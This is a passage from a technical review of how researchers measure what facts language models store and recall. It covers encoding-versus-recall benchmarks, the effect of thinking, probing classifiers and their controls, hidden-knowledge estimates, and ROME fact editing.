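| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
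| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encodes but fails to recall 26% of all facts, and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, these failures drop to 11% and 12%. The models can therefore produce, in another setting, most of the facts they get wrong in the test.

Part of the gap between the two tests comes from their definitions, because encoding requires one success and knowledge requires four. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong*, a blog post from August 2026, also makes this objection. Among the facts that GPT-5 encodes, it passes both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If knowledge required only the direct questions, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall would drop from about 35% to 17%, so roughly half of the gap comes from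 also requiring the reverse direction.

The same figures imply that, without thinking, GPT-5 can answer in at least one direction for about 92% of the facts it encodes. A "recall failure" in this study therefore usually means that the model can answer some versions of the question but not others.

The researchers tried five other thresholds to check whether the choice of 0.5 matters. Even at 0.99, which in practice requires every graded answer to be right, the best models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of their errors. A few lucky answers are therefore unlikely to explain the encoding rate, but this check doesn't address the difference between passing one task and passing four.

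The encoding rate could also be too high because the source text helps a model guess. A hundred words about a Scottish band of the 1980s narrow down who its bassist might be. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini select answers that the preceding text didn't give away. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the text doesn't make the answers obvious to every model, but a stronger model can guess better from the same clues. A useful control would be to run the encoding tasks on articles about events after a model's training ended. Its score would estimate how often it can guess correctly.

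Larger Gemma models are much better at recalling the facts they encode. Direct recall rises from 6% of encoded facts in the 1B version to 24%, 37% and 47% in the 4B, 12B and 27B versions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size improves encoding more than recall, because recall failures did not decrease between the 1B and 27B versions. But larger models encode more facts, so there are more facts they can fail to recall.

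### Rare facts

The researchers used the number of visits to a fact's Wikipedia page to estimate how well known the fact is, and compared the least visited fifth of the facts with the most visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the fact | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalls it directly, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
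| Gain in recall from thinking | 11.3 points | 20.1 points | |

Calderon and colleagues argue that the best models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them, because the gap between rare and common facts is much larger in recall than in encoding. Earlier research usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to limited storage.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro's encoding scores are close to the maximum and have little room to differ. In relative terms, its failure rate rises more for encoding than for direct recall. It fails to encode 0.5% of facts from popular pages and 5.5% of those from unpopular ones, an elevenfold increase, while its failures of direct recall rise from 15.4% to 36.7%, or about 2.4 times. The elevenfold figure is imprecise, since 0.5% of a fifth of the benchmark is about two facts. But if rare facts were simply stored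 more weakly, an easy test would still detect most of them and a hard test would miss many, as the table shows.

So there may be no sharp line between a missing fact and an inaccessible one. The encoding test is still useful because it shows that the weights contain enough for the model to produce the fact under favourable conditions.

### Reverse questions and rewording

Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts when asked reverse questions than when asked direct ones. But in multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, since the models can recognise answers they fail to produce.

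The researchers also checked whether their method had made reverse questions seem harder than direct ones. Both encoding tasks ask for the object, as the direct questions do, so looking only at encoded facts could favour the direct questions. But reverse questions were still harder when the researchers included all the facts, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

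The multiple-choice result doesn't show that the models have stored the link in both directions, because a model that had stored only the forward link, from the band to its bassist, could produce the same pattern of results. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson offers "Love and Money" as an option, and a model can use the forward link from that name to confirm the answer. The open question doesn't include the band's name, so the model can't use the forward link this way.

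Multiple choice is also easier because a model can eliminate implausible options. In the same example, the question itself rules out one wrong option, Friends Again. Random guessing isn't a serious problem, because the researchers shuffle the options and a model that picks blindly has only a 2.7% chance of getting at least five out of eight. Success by elimination is harder to exclude. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models which almost never produce the right answer in some categories still prefer it to a random wrong one at least 50% of the time. With two options, chance alone would give 50%, so the lowest of these scores are no evidence of knowledge.

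Each question in the study had two versions. One reused words from the article and the other sounded like something a person might ask, but the models did about equally well on both. Borrowing a few words from Wikipedia therefore isn't what makes the encoding tasks easier, so the longer context must help in some other way.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helps a lot with recalling the facts in WikiProfile, even though each takes a single step and can't be broken down into smaller problems. With thinking, GPT-5 recovers 64% of the facts that it encodes but doesn't recall without thinking, and models trained to think recover 40–65% of such facts. For facts that a model doesn't encode, the figure is less than 20%. Thinking also helps more where recall without it is weaker. GPT-5 gains 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduces the gap from 9 points to 2.

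Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps models answer correctly. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck, let the model deduce the fact from others, or help it retrieve the fact itself. More variety alone doesn't explain the results for models trained to think, because thinking increased the share of questions they answered correctly almost every time. It could explain the results for most of the Gemma models, which the researchers only told to reason step by step. With that instruction, they more often got at least one answer right but were less often consistently right. Training a model to think may therefore matter, though the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

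It is harder to rule out that the model deduces the answer while thinking. Thinking helps more with encoded facts, as one would expect if it aided retrieval, but a model that encodes a fact probably also encodes related facts from which it could deduce the answer. The unencoded facts may also be harder. And some facts close to the pass mark would move from failure to success in any second run, so repeating the test without thinking would give a useful baseline for the recovery rate.

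### Extra computation and related facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with WikiProfile, tested how thinking helps. The researchers asked three models, in which thinking can be switched on and off, 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product.

They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a correct answer has a 1% chance of appearing on each try, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries, so this measure can detect facts that a single attempt would almost always miss. Thinking raised *pass@k* for every model on both sets of questions, in some cases almost doubling it. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than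 simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

One explanation is that thinking lets the model do more computation before it answers. Each thinking token adds a position at which the layers can process the question, and attention can draw on the results when the model writes its answer. To test whether this helps even when the thinking has no useful content, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length.

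| Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on one attempt | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Thinking replaced with repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking (on slightly fewer questions) | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Part of this gain could come from the switch to thinking mode, if the model works better in that mode. But the filler also did better than a single "Let me think." in the same mode, so its length matters. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and fell beyond that. On a combined measure that gives more weight to many attempts, no amount of filler matched ordinary thinking, so the content of the thinking seems to matter too.

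The thinking text often mentions related facts, and these might help the model recall the answer, much as the source text does in WikiProfile's encoding tasks. Gekhman and colleagues call this *factual priming*. To test it, they extracted the facts from each thinking text, removed those that repeated the question or stated its answer, and gave the rest to the model as context with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of the same length. The benefit was smaller but remained when they removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all.

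In one example, the model has to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it names someone from a much earlier dynasty. Given a list of the other kings, it correctly names Birendra, but given filler of the same length, it names the seventh king. The researchers present this as a classic case of priming, but finding the missing king in a numbered list looks more like deduction. The example shows how hard it is to separate priming from deduction, even when a question seems to ask for one fact.

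A model can also recall related facts incorrectly. The researchers used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact in the thinking text. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts were correct, but only 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when they compared several attempts at the same question, which is better evidence that false facts cause wrong answers, although a poor start to an attempt could cause both. Elhelo and colleagues' ablation experiments suggest that thinking also helps by letting a model reach the same fact by other routes.

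### Training for better recall

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) provides independent evidence from other models. Thinking raised accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions from 45.2% to 60.1% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 41.4% to 55.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%. Like the smallest Gemma model, it may have had few stored facts to recover.

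Adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised accuracy slightly further in all four models Ma and Hewitt tested, including GPT-5.2, which went from 90.8% to 91.5%. On mathematics problems, the same instruction lowered the accuracy of the other three. They infer that models trained to reason about mathematics and code have not learned the best way to retrieve the knowledge stored in their weights.

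They then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers to TriviaQA questions and let it find its own way of thinking. The amount of improvement depends on the marking:

| Test | Exact match, before and after | More lenient marking, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
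| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

Much of the gain under exact match came from learning to give answers in the expected form. The lenient marking measures recall better, because it looks for an accepted answer within the phrase that another model extracts from the reply. By that measure, the improvement carried over to Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, but the gain on the harder SimpleQA was not significant. The model's thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and did not look better reasoned. When the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often just stated the right answer earlier.

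*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning can turn rare correct answers into reliable direct recall by rewarding the model when it produces them. The method can't help if the model never produces the right answer during training, whether the fact is missing or just very hard to reach.

### Facts from Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues measured the 95–98% encoding rate on facts they chose because models were likely to have stored them, so that even small models would encode some. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how many facts about the world these models hold. The opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article is a favourable source, and even the "rare" facts concern subjects that have an article. A fact that appears once in a local newspaper or a scientific appendix is a much harder test.

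Their manual review could also have raised the scores slightly, because it looked for faults only where models had failed. They inspected 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 because the questions were poor. The review affected less than 2% of the facts. They found three errors in another 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, so bad questions can't explain most of the recall failures.

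*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that storage still limits what models know, citing studies in which accuracy on rare facts keeps rising with the logarithm of model size across a thousandfold range. This is compatible with WikiProfile's results if the leading models have stored most of the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles but much less beyond them. Better recall would then help mainly with fairly well-known facts, and obscure ones would still need more storage.

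The results may also be out of date. A summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that two of the researchers published in August 2026 still covers the same 13 models, none released in 2026. Other benchmarks can show that newer models answer more questions correctly, but not why. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. On WikiProfile, the two models encode nearly the same share of facts (97.5% and 98.1%), while direct recall rises from 66.4% to 72.2%. The gain on SimpleQA Verified may come from better recall of facts that both models store, or from the newer model storing more of the benchmark's difficult facts. SimpleQA Verified has no encoding tasks, so its scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

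## Can a classifier trained on activations replace questions?

A classifier can sometimes pick out a right answer that a language model never gives, because it reads the model's activations instead of its replies. This would avoid some of the problems with wording questions and marking answers. But researchers have to train the classifier on questions whose answers they already know, and the classifier can do well for reasons that have little to do with what the model has stored.

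### How to train a probe

A *probing classifier*, or probe, is a small model that predicts something from another model's activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in an activation vector $h$ by a learned weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements about capitals from false ones. She runs the model on 1,000 statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", and records one layer's activation vector at the last token. Gradient descent fits the probe's $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels "true" and "false" for 800 of the statements, while the language model's weights stay fixed. She tests the probe on the other 200.

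If a probe correctly labels 90% of statements about capital cities as true or false, the activations contain something that correlates with truth, but it may not be knowledge of capitals. For example, if Lyon appears only in false statements, the probe can score well by rejecting any statement that mentions Lyon. The test should therefore use countries and cities absent from the probe's training set.

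### Control tasks and selectivity

Activations carry so much detail about the input that a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They used ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer, and probes that predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

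Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs and keep it in every sentence. ELMo has no reason to represent these arbitrary tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
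|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 neurons does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

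Other researchers accept the need for a baseline but dispute the use of random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they make the task unnatural. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, which rewards memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method got 74% of random tags right. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

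A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's thinking would restore the right answer when patched in. Earlier activations restore it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

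Random labels are less useful as a control when testing factual knowledge. If the test uses countries the probe wasn't trained on, no probe can predict their random labels better than chance, so any probe that predicts the real labels well looks selective. The shortcuts that matter here are those that carry over to new questions, such as the form of an answer or how famous the subject is.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

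A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. To check whether the model uses it, researchers can shift the activations along the probe's direction $w$ and see whether the output changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits Marks and Tegmark with the best-known example. They used probes to find directions that separate true statements from false ones, then flipped the model's outputs by intervening on those directions.

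Low probe accuracy is weak evidence that information is absent. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer to predict the right option in multiple-choice questions before the model answered. They point out that accuracy near the baseline shows only that the probe cannot recover the answer with that prompt and at that token.

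### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers to a question about it. If $A^+$ is the set of right answers, $A^-$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and $S(a)$ the score of answer $a$, then

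$$K = \frac{1}{|A^+|\,|A^-|} \sum_{a \in A^+} \sum_{b \in A^-} \mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(b)].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 when the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K$ is the share of pairs in the correct order. The full definition averages $K$ over different wordings of the question.

*Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* compares four scoring methods. Two use the probability that the model generates the answer, either unadjusted or adjusted for length. The third uses the probability the model assigns to "correct" when it is given the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. These three scores are *external* because they rely only on output probabilities. The fourth is *internal* and comes from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if the internal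 score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score.

One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B scored these candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Right? | Generation | Generation, adjusted for length | Judged correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
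| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so $K$ is 3/8. When the model judges the answers, "Volvo" scores higher than two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three, which makes five correctly ranked pairs. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

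$K$ depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. The probe scores "Volvo" barely above "BMW Group" and gives every candidate a probability below 0.5, so if it were used simply to label each answer right or wrong, it would have labeled both right answers wrong.

### A thousand answers to each question

The test set had about 1,700 closed-book questions for each of three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or an artist's record label. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. They used only one wording of each question to save computation.

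Each model gave its most probable answer and then 1,000 more with random sampling. Another language model graded them all. In 64% of cases the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external score for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to scoring 0.70 instead of 0.50, for example. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method, and it explains Llama's small gap, since the probe outscored the other two methods by much more.

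The size of the gap therefore depends on which external scores the researchers try. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three. A better prompt for judging answers might narrow the gap, just as better prompts raised BERT's scores on LAMA.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% under stricter conditions, which rule out any other correct answer among the samples and require a generation probability below 1%. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, because the lists for questions about spouses had more than 200 wrong candidates on average, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

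An answer that is "never generated" in 1,000 samples is rare, but the model may still be able to generate it. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.3% per sample has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

The probe improves answers only modestly. On average, the models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Gemma gained only one point despite having the largest gap. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised average accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

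### Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

The probe is unlikely to have learned the tested facts from its own training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test. For relations between people, such as marriage, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Training on only 1,000 questions worked almost as well, as one would expect if the probe had learned a general way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

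The researchers also took two precautions to keep the probe from learning to detect something other than whether an answer is right. If they had made up the wrong answers used in training, the probe could have learned to recognise answers that the model finds improbable, so they used the model's own wrong answers. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, the probe could have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question at all. They therefore trained it only on questions where the model's most probable answer was right, and paired that answer with a wrong one to the same question. They did not test whether these precautions made a difference.

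A shortcut based on the text of the answers could still help the probe. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right, without any knowledge of buses. The researchers removed questions that contained the full reference answer, but this one stayed in because it contains only "Volvo", not "Volvo Buses". The rule would not help much with spouses or authors, where the gap also appeared, but there may be other shortcuts. The right answers used in training were each model's most probable ones, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more common. The probe might therefore have learned to prefer answers that look tidy.

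Two further controls would help to settle this. One is a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer, and the other is the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Zhong and colleagues used a random-weights control for prompts found by search. Any score that either control achieves can't come from facts in the model's weights.

Even a probe that used no shortcuts would test recognition, because each candidate answer is part of the input. The name "Volvo Buses" may give the model the context it needs to retrieve what it has stored about that company, as the opening of an article does in WikiProfile's encoding tasks. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the weights link the bus to its maker than that the activations already contained the answer when the model wrote "BMW".

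### Is the answer already in the output?

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half were valid conclusions that a single change in meaning had made invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

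The *AUC* measures the probe's performance as the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. A probe tested on forms of argument it had not seen in training reached an AUC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without a probe. The model mostly ranked the conclusions correctly, but its scores were all so high that it answered "yes" even to invalid ones. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logits.

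However, a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. $K$ depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, and a misplaced cut-off shifts every score in the same direction without changing that order. The comparable result is the probe's remaining lead over the logits. That lead was small, but it was measured on judging logical arguments, not recalling facts.

The experiment also shows how much a probe can learn from an answer's form. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. When the models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. With the strictest marking, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for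 the probe.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only its activations on the question. As a control, they trained probes to make the same prediction from another model's activations. For two of three models, the control probes did as well as probes on the model's own activations, even for factual questions. Much of the signal in such a probe therefore comes from the question's difficulty, which any similar model's activations also reflect.

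The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions. On the rest, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage. When the test included a fourth, larger model, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 AUC. It grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards and was absent for mathematics problems, which fits the idea that it reflects what each model can recall. *Inside-Out* avoids the problem of question difficulty in a different way, by comparing answers to the same question.

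### Estimating knowledge before any answer

A probe can estimate how much a model knows about a subject from the subject's name, instead of testing one answer at a time. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) introduced such a probe, called KEEN. They gave each model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon, and averaged the vectors at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. KEEN uses this average to estimate the share of questions about Napoleon that the model would answer correctly.

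The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and KEEN was tested on subjects it had not seen in training. Across six models, its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. KEEN also can't identify which facts a model knows. It might predict 55% accuracy for Napoleon without showing whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

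Some of KEEN's success may come from recognising types of subject. In a version that reads the vectors as token scores, "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the estimate for one model or another. The models also knew more about politicians, footballers and films than about the average subject. A probe could learn this pattern and still fail to distinguish a well-known film from an obscure one, so measuring the correlation within each type would be useful.

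An experiment with further training gives better evidence that KEEN detects knowledge of particular subjects. After the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject, accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 on average and KEEN's estimate by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but KEEN's estimates for them hardly changed. Either KEEN failed to detect the loss, or the model still had the information but no longer used it.

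Activation patching supported the second explanation. The researchers picked 85 subjects for which accuracy had fallen (from 0.50 to 0.24 on average) but KEEN's estimate had not. They took the vectors for the subject's name from a middle layer of the retrained model and copied them into its second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the layers between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost to its original level. The later layers had apparently been suppressing answers that the middle layers still supported. Because the researchers chose subjects where KEEN and the model's answers disagreed, the result doesn't show how common this suppression is.

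### Another proxy

A probe still needs a proxy task. Its result depends on the input, such as a particular wording of a question, and on the candidate answers researchers supply. It also needs training examples with known answers, which for KEEN were the models' scores on ordinary questions.

A probe trained on one set of questions may not work on another. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes earlier work in which signals of factual accuracy transferred poorly between datasets for different tasks. Probes would be much closer to a direct reading of a model's knowledge if researchers could find a single direction for truth in its activations and use it for any fact.

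*LUMOS* (2026) raises the separate problem that studies of outputs or activations rarely check what was in the model's training data. Without this check, a probe can't show whether the model has stored a fact or inferred it from others. The probes that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on invented biographies avoided this problem.

A probe has the advantage that the model doesn't have to produce the answer. If the probe ranks the right answer first for facts it wasn't trained on, and does so more often than rankings based on the output probabilities or on the text alone, the weights probably contain more than questions reveal. *Inside-Out* shows that its probe beats the output probabilities it tested, but does not yet show that it beats the text alone. For closed models, outsiders still have to rely on questions.

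## Does changing a fact show where it was stored, or that it is gone?

Probes only read a model's activations, but researchers can also change its weights and see how its answers change. If rewriting one matrix makes a model place a Turkish university in Scotland, that doesn't show that the matrix stored the university's location, because such edits often work in layers where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact. It also doesn't show that the old fact is gone, because the weights may still contain it even if the model no longer gives it as an answer.

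### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, followed their causal traces with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME changes a single matrix, $W$, which turns the neurons' activations in one MLP layer into that layer's output. It treats $W$ as an associative memory. The *key* is the vector of all the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject, and the *value* is the output that $W$ returns for it.

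Suppose we want a model to complete "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow" instead of "Ankara". ROME runs the model on the university's name, preceded by various short random texts, and averages the activations to get a key $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Glasgow" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Gazi University is a", so that the university remains a university. Up to this point, the weights are unchanged. ROME now replaces $W$ with

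$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The vector $\Lambda$ is the difference between the output we want and the current one, scaled so that $\hat W k_*$ equals $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, represents which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the edit's effect on the outputs for those keys.

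The two-by-two matrix that stored Paris for France and Rome for Italy shows how this works. To make Rome the capital of France, take France's vector $(1, 0)$ as the key and Rome's vector $(-0.6, 0.8)$ as the new value. If $C$ is calculated from the vectors for France and Italy, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1, -0.75)$, and the edit gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 & -0.48 \\ 1.08 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1.04 \\ -0.28 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.60 & 0.30 \\ 0.80 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}.$$

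The query for France now returns Rome's vector, and the query for Italy still returns $(-0.12, 1.16)$. The edit changed all four numbers but only one answer. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so an edit can keep side effects small but not eliminate them.

The added matrix is rank-one, meaning it is the product of two vectors. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify edited layers.

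### One fact through three tests

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test such edits. Each of its 21,919 records proposes a false fact, and the one about Gazi University includes these prompts:

| Test | Example prompt | Passes if the model prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow to Ankara |
| Paraphrase | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow to Ankara |
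| Neighbours | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara to Glasgow |

The neighbours are other organisations in Ankara, which the edit should leave there. They are a harder test than randomly chosen facts because their keys are likely to resemble the university's. The researchers edited 7,500 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2, one at a time, with these pass rates:

| | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbours |
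|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Unrestricted fine-tuning also changes the answers for many of the neighbours, and restricted fine-tuning often changes the answer only for the original wording. ROME mostly avoids both problems. But these scores only measure whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a model that gave the new answer, "Glasgow", a probability of 3% and the old answer, "Ankara", 2% would pass. After a ROME edit, the new answer's probability was on average 98 percentage points higher than the old one's in the original wording, and 63 points higher in paraphrases.

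Researchers can also check an edit by having the model write free text. Meng and colleagues used two methods to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After they fine-tuned attention weights in a late layer, the model wrote that the tower was in Rome, but when asked what the tower was, it called it a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it opposite St. Peter's Basilica, so the edit had evidently changed more than one sentence. But ROME sometimes changes too much. After an edit to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

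### Causal tracing and edit success

Meng and colleagues also took ROME's success as evidence about where facts are stored. When they edited different layers and tokens, the edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing also showed strong effects on average.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds for individual facts. They used 652 CounterFact facts that the 28-layer GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

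$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raised "Glasgow" from 0.02 to 0.90 would score $0.88/0.98 \approx 0.90$.

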